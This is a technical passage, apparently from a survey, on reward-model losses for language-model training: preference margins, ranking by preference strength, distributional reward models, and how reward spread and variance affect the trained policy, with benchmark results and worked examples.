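The margin can therefore depend on unrelated prompts in the same batch. A preferred answer about New Zealand may be matched mostly with rejected answers to other questions, because matching it with its own rejected answer, which is on the same subject, often incurs a high penalty. This weakens the connection between the margin and the pair's own difficulty.

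Li's team trained a two-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Their method reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for Bradley–Terry and 66.1% with a fixed margin of 1. When the team corrupted 20% of the training labels, the method averaged 76.2% on three other tests, compared with 72.4% for Bradley–Terry.

*APLOT* and *ChARM* change the relative sizes of reward gaps in opposite directions. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap for a 99% win rate is 11.3 times the gap for a 60% win rate. Adding a margin of 1 only to the 60% pair, as in *APLOT*, reduces this ratio to 6.3. Adding it only to the 99% pair, as in *ChARM*, raises the ratio to 13.8. Both methods improved accuracy, although they can't both give better estimates of preference strength. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can't show which set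 of gaps is closer to the truth.

Using the model's own confidence is also circular. Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned to favour long stories, and an annotator prefers a shorter one. The model scores the shorter story 1 point lower (d = −1) and assigns the longer one a higher probability (m = −2). Without a margin, the slope of the loss is 0.73. With Fang and colleagues' margin it is 0.27, so the label that could correct the mistake has much less effect. Reducing the label's influence would be right if the annotator had made an error, but the model's confidence would be the same in that case.

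Li and colleagues' margins carry a different risk. Two equally good stories tend to be similar and have close scores, so they are likely to get a large margin. If only one person has compared them, training then uses that almost arbitrary choice to push their scores apart more strongly than Bradley–Terry would.

As an independent check, Fang's team asked GPT-4o to estimate the margin for each pair in a general preference dataset. The resulting model scored 88.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.4% for Bradley–Terry and 90.5% with the model's own margins. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, GPT-4o's margins did slightly worse than no margins (66.2% against 66.8%). GPT-4o may be bad at estimating preference strength, but the result is also consistent with margins helping mainly by changing how training proceeds rather than by supplying information about strength.

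### Ranking the comparisons themselves

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) takes information about preference strength from outside the model. People often choose faster when their preference is strong, and several annotators are more likely to agree about an obvious difference. But five seconds may be slow for one annotator and fast for another, so *ResponseRank* uses only the order of the response times, and only within groups where times are comparable, such as one annotator's comparisons.

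The method sorts the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest. Let s_1, …, s_k be their reward gaps, winner minus loser, in that order. An anchor with a fixed score of 0 goes at the bottom. The Plackett–Luce model then gives this order the probability

product over j of exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + … + exp(s_k) + 1).

The 1 in the formula is exp(0), the anchor's term. Placing every comparison above the anchor favours positive gaps, so the loss learns the direction of each preference as well as its strength. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes sigmoid(s_1), which is the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix in comparisons that have no strength signal.

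Suppose an annotator takes one second to pick "Wellington" over "Auckland" as New Zealand's capital and ten seconds to pick one story over another. If the model gives one pair a reward gap of 2 and the other a gap of 1, the total Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 regardless of which pair has the larger gap. The *ResponseRank* loss is 0.72 if the capital pair has the larger gap and 1.53 if the story pair does.

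The proof of reward collapse no longer applies because it treats each prompt separately. Here, a group can contain comparisons from several prompts, so the best scores for one prompt depend on how strong its preferences are relative to those for the other prompts.

Ranking comparisons by strength of preference also gives more information about the scores than ranking responses does. Suppose three stories have scores of 1, x and 0. If the preference for the first over the second is stronger than the preference for the second over the third, x must be below ½. Adding a story with a score at the midpoint of x's remaining range allows another comparison of score gaps, which halves that range. With a rich enough set of responses, the order of the gaps determines every score once a zero and a unit are chosen. Suppes and Winet proved a result of this kind in 1955, showing that the order of utility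 differences identifies utility up to a positive linear transformation.

A ranking of comparisons could have revealed how the response lengths were spaced in Song and colleagues' experiment, which ordinary labels could not. For lengths of 60, 58, 31 and 29 words, the gap between the second and third responses is far larger than the other two gaps between neighbours, whereas evenly spaced lengths would have equal gaps.

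Real prompts have only a few responses, so the order of their gaps narrows the spacing to a range. The loss also keeps falling as all the gaps grow while staying in the right order, so their final size still depends on when training stops.

### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

Because accuracy ignores the size of reward gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues propose another measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Let u be the true utility and r the learned reward, and let X and X' be two independent items from the data. Then

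PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X')| and |r(X) − r(X')|.

A PDC of 1 means the learned gaps are a perfect linear function of the true ones, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the PDC. The PDC also doesn't measure direction, so a model that reversed every preference could still have a PDC of 1. It is meant to be used alongside accuracy.

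True utilities are known only in simulations, so Kaufmann's team generated items with 20 attributes, used a random neural network as the true utility, and trained small networks on 50 comparisons. Five groups had different typical response times. Choices were always correct in one version, had Bradley–Terry noise in another, and in a third followed a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The table gives the average PDC over 100 trials.

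| Method | No noise | Bradley–Terry noise | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResponseRank* | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| *ResponseRank* without groups | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| *ResponseRank* with shuffled times | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

*ResponseRank* matched the Bradley–Terry results with 61% to 83% of the data. It also raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.1% without noise and from 76.3% to 77.7% with drift-diffusion choices. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the strength signal, not the form of the loss. But using a misleading signal gave worse results than using none, as did comparing a good signal across groups with different response speeds.

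Bradley–Terry scored 0.53 in the test without noise. The choices in that test never conflicted, so the network must have learned something about preference strength by generalising across pairs, as Hong's robot experiments also suggest.

### Agreement works better than response time

For language, Kaufmann's team used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses and said whether their preference was clear or slight. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 30 times with each method, using one randomly chosen person's preference for each pair and a separate signal for strength. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2:

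| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Ordering by response time worked no better than a random order. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several aspects of each response and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. That time correlated at 0.47 with text length and only −0.05 with agreement. Datasets with simpler instructions might give better results, but response time is not yet a free source of information about preference strength in language data.

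Training with the agreement signal matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so the method did not save human labour. Kaufmann and colleagues present the experiment as a test of what a good signal can do.

The signal counts a clear vote as 1 and a slight vote as ½, subtracts votes for the losing response, and divides by four. This partly solves the problem of the story with a typo, where nearly everyone agrees about a small difference. If all four annotators called that preference slight, the pair would score 0.5, while four clear votes for "Wellington" over "Auckland" would score 1. But three clear votes against one clear vote also score 0.5, so the signal can still give a weak preference that everyone shares the same score as a strong one that people dispute.

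Agreement is closely related to the win rate, so it could also be used directly as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss. Kaufmann's team tried two versions of this. One raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points and the other lowered it by 0.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Ranking the comparisons may have worked better because four votes give only a rough estimate of a win rate, and ranking depends less on the exact estimate.

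In some methods, annotators report directly how strong their preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two. In the first, annotators move a slider to show how much they prefer a response. In the second, they pick the easier of two comparisons and then judge it. This ranks comparisons without relying on response times, but annotators must assess how hard their own decisions are.

### Have these losses separated closed and open-ended prompts?

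The four papers evaluate their losses by accuracy, win rates, policy returns and, in simulations, the PDC. None of these measures shows whether closed and open-ended prompts ended up with different reward distributions. The PDC can be high even under complete reward collapse. Suppose every prompt's four responses get rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Across the six pairs of responses, the PDC is 0.99 on a prompt whose true scores are evenly spaced and 0.74 on one whose true scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

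The closest evidence comes from the RewardBench 2 category with several correct answers per prompt, which is sensitive to how rewards are spaced. Kaufmann and colleagues report that agreement-based ranking improved scores in this category, along with safety and mathematics. The improvement in this category suggests better spacing on some closed prompts. The category has no open-ended prompts, so it can't show whether spacing now differs between open-ended and closed prompts.

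Of these methods, *ResponseRank* is the most likely to produce a justified difference between prompts, because its information about strength doesn't come from the model. But if stories and factual questions are in the same group, response times could make preferences between stories look weak even when they are strong, because stories take longer to read than city names. Separate groups would remove this bias, but they would also remove the comparisons that show which kind of prompt should have the wider range of rewards.

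Training also left out ties, which made up 26% of MultiPref's annotations. They may be the most useful labels for open-ended prompts because they identify responses that should have nearly equal rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest adding them as examples of very weak preferences.

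## Reward models that predict a distribution for each response

Two stories can have the same average rating even if one divides readers and the other leaves everyone mildly pleased. A reward model that outputs a single number scores them equally, which hides the disagreement. Some newer models instead output a distribution of scores for each response, which is meant to describe how different people would rate it. This rater distribution differs from the reward distribution that Song and colleagues were concerned with, which covers a prompt's different responses.

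### From one distribution to the other

One can calculate a prompt's reward distribution from rater distributions. Suppose a model predicts that people's scores for response y have mean μ(y) and variance σ²(y), and that a developer samples many responses to the prompt. The means μ(y) form the reward distribution. Pooling all the predicted scores gives the distribution of individual ratings, whose variance has two parts:

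variance of pooled scores = variance of μ(y) + average of σ²(y).

Differences between responses account for 27% of the pooled variance for the four stories in the first section's invented table, and 99% (3.81 out of 3.85) for the four answers about New Zealand's capital.

If half of a prompt's pooled ratings are 1 and half are 5, the prompt could have right and wrong answers, or readers could disagree about every response. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to know which response each score belongs to.

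### What ordinary training does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on the pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate.

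The result follows from the fact, used in an earlier section, that the best Bradley–Terry scores match each response's average win rate. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often, and let u(c) be the learned score of response c. Define

G(t) = average over all responses c of sigmoid(t − u(c)).

G(u(a)) is the model's predicted average win rate for response a, if a comparison of a with itself counts as an even split. At the minimum of the loss, this prediction equals a's actual average win rate. Since G is the same increasing function for every response, a response with a higher average win rate then has a higher score.

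This can hurt a minority with strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2,

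so a model trained on ratings with squared error would score a response 3.2 points higher for including it. But that response wins only 20% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it log(0.2/0.8), or 1.39 points, lower. The score would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 to the minority.

Borda ranking can also go wrong when the majority is right about every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values response C at 2.

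| Response | Average value | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 57% | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 60% | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 33% | 0 |

A beats both of the others 60% of the time, but B ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time.

A response's Borda count is also its average percentile in people's individual rankings. A student who badly needs a grant can move the response from the bottom of their own ranking to the top, but no further. This limit can be useful, because averaging raw scores would let a few people with extreme views decide the result. But Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking their favourite's closest rival last.

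If people's disagreement has the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others, so it would help to know which responses do.

### Learning a variance from comparisons

Distributional preference learning comes in two variants. The mean-and-variance model outputs a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a person prefers a to b, the loss is

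−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. With the same σ for every response, this is the probit link. Otherwise, a response with a large σ has predicted win rates closer to 50%. If a leads b by 2 and both have σ = 1, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. Raising σ(b) to 3 lowers this to 74%.

The categorical model instead outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so its distribution can have several peaks. Its predicted win rate for response a over response b is the probability that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b, with ties counting as half.

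Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while each option a above 0.8 was worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average value rises steadily across the range, but the average win rate drops from about 90% to 45% at 0.8. Ordinary training reproduced this drop, and the distributional models correctly predicted high variance above 0.8.

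They then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's comparison data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The original prompts revealed which aim applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. They measured hidden disagreement with r², the variance of the predicted means divided by the total variance. This splits the variance in the same way as the pooling formula, but over a whole dataset.

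| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both models, the estimated share of variance due to disagreement was higher when the data mixed the two aims, although neither model was given the aim for each pair. But r² for the helpfulness data was 0.89 with one model and 0.63 with the other, so it depends heavily on the form of the model. Comparing r² between datasets is therefore safer than treating it as a measure of how much of the variance disagreement causes.

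For a second test, on individual responses, the team collected 187 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful response to a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The harmful response is often more helpful, so the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and its variance should be high. Ranking by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of the mean reduced the share of pairs in which the harmful response won from 32% to 13% for the categorical model, and from 31% to 20% for the mean-and-variance model. The ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed the same for the categorical model and fell by two points for the mean-and-variance model. The predicted variance therefore seems to identify at least one kind of contested response.

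### Different distributions, same comparisons

These losses are proper for the win rate, but different score distributions can predict the same win rate. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half of the population and −1 to the other half. B's average is 1, and people choose it half of the time. If b were worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, they would still choose it half of the time, but its average would be −1. Even unlimited comparisons can't show whether b is better than a on average.

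Suppose half of readers rate a sentimental story 1 and half rate it 5, while everyone rates a plain story 3. A model correctly predicts the plain story's ratings and makes one of three predictions about the sentimental story. The table compares the expected losses for each prediction. The comparison column uses people's choices between the two stories, and the other two columns use individual ratings of the sentimental story. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the scoring rule for numerical outcomes described earlier.

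| Predicted ratings | Comparison loss | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 (true) | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.61 |
| All 3 | 0.69 | 2.0 | Infinite |

The comparison loss can't tell the predictions apart because all three imply an even split. Ratings from several people would identify the right one.

Comparisons with other responses can reveal something about the spread. A story that everyone rates 4 would beat the plain story every time but lose to the sentimental one half the time. If all of a prompt's responses are about equally popular, as many good answers to open-ended prompts are, there are few such comparisons, and the normal model fits equally well whatever variances it assigns. Replacing the normal curve with a mixture of normal curves allows more shapes but adds no information, because the training signal is still the win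 rate.

The units are arbitrary too. Doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged.

These models also draw the two scores independently, even though one person judges both responses. In the earlier example of a sentimental story and a copy with a typo, 99% of people prefer the clean version. Readers who dislike sentimental stories dislike both versions, so disagreement about the genre cancels out in the comparison, but it doesn't cancel out when the scores are drawn independently. If both versions have the variance of the sentimental story in the first section's table (2.64), a 99% win rate requires their means to be 5.3 points apart, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The model has to understate the disagreement or exaggerate the harm done by the typo, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

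### Fixing the scale with good, normal and bad

One way to give the scores a fixed meaning is to add labels for absolute quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to rate each response from 1 to 9. It needs no new output layer, since it reads the probabilities that the language model assigns to the nine digits and rescales them to add up to one. If S_c is the rating of the chosen response and S_r that of the rejected one, the basic loss is

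−log P(S_c > S_r),

with the two ratings drawn independently.

This loss counts ties as failures, whereas the categorical model counts them as half a win. If everyone would rate two correct answers 9, predicting exactly that gives P(S_c > S_r) = 0 and an infinite loss. When people prefer each of two responses half of the time, the expected loss is lowest if the predicted ratings never tie. The model can achieve this by always predicting 2 for one response and predicting 1 or 3 with equal probability for the other. So the loss can produce a two-peaked distribution for a response that nobody disagrees about, and it isn't proper for the rater distribution even when people compare the same pair many times.

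The quality labels divide the scale into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9). In the simplest version, training on a good response that beat a bad one minimises

−log P(S_c is 7 to 9) − log P(S_r is 1 to 3).

These two terms are the log scores for the two labels. If several people labelled each response, and the choice of pairs didn't distort the mix of labels, this part of the loss would be strictly proper for the probabilities of good, normal and bad. It doesn't determine whether a good response should get a 7 or a 9.

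*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats that as a defect, because the loss no longer pushes the chosen response's rating up within its range. The final method, region flooding tuning, restores this push by enlarging the set of rating pairs that count as correct from a square block to a triangle. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness. The step therefore seems to help with ranking, but the extra movement towards the ends of each range comes from the formula, not from anything a labeller recorded.

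The training set had 130,000 samples from public preference datasets, and the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered its score by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. Adding quality labels raised that model's score on PPE Correctness from 66.1% to 67.3% but slightly lowered its average over four benchmarks, from 74.2% to 73.9%. An AI system had assigned most of the general labels, with some manual correction, and according to the paper these labels may have been noisy. The improvement was more consistent on role-play data with finer manual labels. A 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 68.1% to 70.2% when training combined labelled role-play data with unlabelled general comparisons.

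The labels also made the scores more meaningful in absolute terms. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Experts also picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones, and the model trained with labels mostly rated the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed threshold between good and bad, because all the scores for a prompt can shift by the same amount without changing the loss.

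But the calibration test compared each response with one correct quality level, not with several people's ratings, so a model could do well on it and still misjudge how much readers disagree. The two clusters of ratings in the other test were to be expected, since the experts had left out everything in between.

### Distributions with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* learns from ratings and doesn't fix the distribution's shape in advance. It borrows a technique from image generation. Training takes a recorded rating r, adds random noise ε, and has a small network predict the noise from the result and from a language model's representation of the response. For a noise level set by α between 0 and 1, the noisy rating is

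√α · r + √(1 − α) · ε,

and the loss is the squared error between the predicted noise and ε. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one sample. Repeating this 32 times gives a histogram.

Squared error can teach a network a whole distribution, even though it elicits only a mean, because the network learns a separate mean for each noisy value and noise level. Suppose people rate a story 1 or 5. A noisy value near 5 probably came from a 5, and one near 3 could have come from either, so the best noise predictions depend on where the ratings lie and how common each one is. Together, these predictions determine the distribution. The loss is therefore proper for the distribution of individual ratings, as long as the training data contain those ratings and not just their averages.

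The main version was trained on 569,000 samples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2% across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM, a model with single-number outputs that used the same training data and underlying language model, so the paper attributes the improvement to the new output layer.

Another version was trained on 273,000 comparisons, with no ratings. Its training targets were invented scores of +½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one. A story that everyone would rate 3 might win half of its comparisons. Half of its targets would then be +½ and half −½, so the noise-prediction loss alone would train the network to predict two peaks. In this version, two peaks can simply mean that a response faced both stronger and weaker rivals. Adding a Bradley–Terry term to the loss changes the exact solution but does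 not supply the missing ratings.

The paper compared the predictions of the version trained on ratings with repeated human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, which use a scale from 0 to 4. People often disagreed about helpfulness, with ratings that differed by at least 2 points for 43% of responses and included both low and high ratings for 24%. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance between predicted and actual helpfulness ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, the model also had the lower Wasserstein distance (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline did slightly better on the two other measures.

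The model predicted several separate peaks for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by 2 or more. This is modest evidence that it detects disagreement. Given how common disagreement was, only about 53% of its multi-peaked predictions would fall on responses with the larger differences, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

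The sampling procedure may be part of the cause. It uses a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the response's effect on the predicted noise. At a guidance of 1, the samples should follow the learned distribution. The default is 7, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.6% to 65.6%. More denoising steps should also bring the samples closer to the learned distribution, but going from 10 steps to 100 reduced accuracy to 49.4%. The developers chose the settings that ranked responses best, which don't necessarily reproduce the distribution learned with the proper loss.

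The spread of the samples is still useful for deciding when to abstain. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, when the model abstained on the 30% of cases in which its samples overlapped most, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

### Rewarding a set of answers with the CRPS

Proper scoring is more straightforward when the outcome is a number that someone can observe. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained language models to predict quantities such as a program's running time or a molecule's solubility. For each input, the model samples 12 answers p_1, …, p_12. If the observed value is y, the reward for the whole set is

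−(average of |p_k − y|) + ½ · (average of |p_k − p_l| over all k and l),

which is the CRPS with its sign reversed. Each answer's own reward is the amount by which the set's reward would fall without it.

Suppose the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Squared error gives them rewards of −4, −1 and −9, so training would discourage the 8 most. Park and colleagues' method gives them 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 earns the same reward as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value, while the 3 earns less because it adds little to what the 4 already covers.

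The formula has a small bias towards narrow distributions, because the average over all k and l includes each answer's zero distance from itself. With 12 answers, the expected reward is highest for a distribution that leaves out roughly the lowest 4% and the highest 4% of outcomes. Averaging only over pairs where k and l differ would correct this.

After the same recalibration for every method, the models' 90% prediction intervals missed their target coverage by an average of 3 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning missed by 15 points, and reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward missed by 42. Predictions also improved. For running times, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.66, against 0.60 for the squared-error reward. A network that output a normal distribution and was trained on the CRPS reached only 0.58, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the improvement.

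A developer could use the same reward to predict ratings by sampling 12 predicted ratings for a response and comparing them with a rating that a person gave. The quality of a story is much more ambiguous than the running time of a program, but the scoring rule needs only an observed number, such as a person's rating.

### Do these models separate open-ended from closed prompts?

None of these papers reports results by prompt type. Siththaranjan's team compared datasets with different labelling aims, the ordinal model's tests cover benchmark accuracy and the quality of individual responses, and *Diffusion Reward Models* groups responses by how much people disagreed about them.

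The closest available comparison is between rated attributes. In HelpSteer2, ratings fell into separate clusters about as often for correctness (27.8% of responses) as for helpfulness (28.2%). In MultiPref, annotators agreed completely on harmlessness for 87% of pairs but gave opposing overall preferences for 46%. Disagreement evidently depends on the question annotators answer, so a rater distribution learned from one question may not carry over to another, even for the same prompt.

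A proper test would calculate the two parts of the pooled variance separately for each prompt. The Infinity-Chat ratings allow this because 25 people rated each of 15 responses, but they cover only open-ended prompts. Sampling error adds about 1/25 of the within-response variance to the variance of the means, which is easy to subtract. Similar ratings of responses to closed prompts, including some wrong answers, would show whether real prompts differ as much as those in the invented table (27% and 99%), and whether any of these models can predict the difference.

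## How the shape of rewards affects the trained policy

Changing the shape of the rewards is useful only if it changes the policy. We can calculate this effect for the optimal policy. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a closed prompt are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.5, the policy formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e², or about 7.4, so the optimal policy is right 88% of the time.

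With two-valued rewards, the result depends on the gap between the values and on how often the reference policy is already right.

| Reward gap (β = 0.5) | Right after training, if 50% right before | Right after training, if 10% right before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
| 1 | 88% | 45% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% |
| 4.6 (Bradley–Terry gap for a 99% win rate) | 99.99% | 99.9% |

With more than two reward values, the spacing between them also affects the policy. For example, the question about New Zealand's capital might have four answers, two right and two wrong, all equally likely under the reference policy. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the optimal policy is right 88% of the time, split evenly between the two right answers. With the collapsed rewards from earlier, 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0, it is right only 80% of the time, giving one right answer 52% of the time and the other 28%. Lowering β to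 0.35 brings accuracy back to 88% but makes the answers less varied, with the right ones at 62% and 26%.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Training often stops well before the policy reaches the optimum, so rewards also affect the trained policy by changing how fast it learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) relates this speed to reward variance, the variance of a prompt's rewards over responses sampled from the current policy.

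The connection is simplest for a policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Raising the number for response y changes the expected reward at a rate of

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average reward).

The sum of the squares of these rates is at most the reward variance. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

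A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin's team prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives are small too. Their theorem covers language models in general. It states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance, averaged over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

The lower bound on training time applies to improving both the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. High variance does not guarantee fast learning, because the bound gives only a minimum.

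High accuracy can't make up for low reward variance because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong but gives one good response a much higher reward than the rest.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true human preferences. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM's reward, which kept the order of responses but narrowed the gaps between their scores. The table lists some of the reward models they used.

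| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, pairs from the policy for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the correlation for accuracy is negative partly because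 they include the compressed reward, which was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

With high variance, the true reward levelled off sooner during longer training on a learned reward and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

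### What this means for narrow rewards

The theorem is a problem for any loss that narrows the range of rewards for some prompts. In the earlier example with many labels per pair, Bradley–Terry gave the capital answers a much wider range of scores than the four stories. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, its initial gradient is about five times as large for the capital answers as for the stories. With the adaptive loss of Hong and colleagues, the ratio is about 250. Training would improve the policy's answers about capitals while barely changing its stories.

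That is fine if the stories really are about equally good. But if the gaps are small because annotators skimmed the stories, the policy will be slow to learn a difference that readers care about. The network's shared weights may help, since what the policy learns from other prompts can also improve its stories. The general theorem doesn't rule out this benefit, because it uses the average variance over all prompts.

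The shapes that Song and colleagues recommend differ less in this respect. Half the rewards at 1 and half at 0 gives a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1, while an even spread gives 0.083. The minimum times for a training set made up entirely of one shape and a training set made up entirely of the other would differ by a factor of only 1.4. The variance also depends on the policy. If a model already answers "Wellington" 99% of the time, the variance of its two-valued rewards is only 0.01.

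### The case for giving every prompt the same distribution

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, deliberately do what Song and colleagues tried to prevent. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

q(x, y) = share of reference responses whose reward is at most r(x, y).

If rewards never tie, a reference response has a 30% chance of falling in the lowest 30%, and the same holds for any other percentage. The new rewards are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, closed or open-ended.

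This makes it possible to calculate Z(x) in the policy formula, known as the partition function. Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on the reward distribution. For the uniform distribution,

Z = ∫ e^(t/β) dt from 0 to 1 = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 for every prompt. Estimating Z from samples of the original rewards is usually impractical because rare, very high rewards dominate the average. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 requires more than 10^40 samples.

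Once Z is known, training needs only one response at a time. Solving the policy formula for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = q(x, y) − β log Z, so QRPO minimises

(q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

DPO compares two responses so that Z cancels. In QRPO, β log Z is 0.77 when β = 0.1, so the target policy raises the probability of the top 23% of reference responses and lowers the rest.

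A good argument for discarding the original spacing is that it mostly reflects the loss function when each prompt has only one ranking. Two reward models that order the responses the same way give identical quantile rewards, whatever utility function their developers used. Every prompt starts with the same reward variance, 1/12, so none starts with nearly flat rewards. β also has the same meaning on every prompt.

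Matrenok and colleagues also prove that the shape often matters little when β is small. Suppose a developer applies an increasing function f to the quantile rewards. A policy with a small β concentrates on the best responses, where f is close to a straight line, so only its slope at the top matters. If the developer adjusts β for that slope, all smooth functions with a positive slope at the top lead to nearly the same policy. This result doesn't cover two-valued rewards, which are flat at the top, so the policy keeps giving probability to all the right answers however small β is.

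The team compared QRPO with three other methods, using the same number of training runs for each. DPO and SimPO learn from preferences, while REBEL fits the differences between the original rewards. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, for two language models and two training datasets.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
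|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

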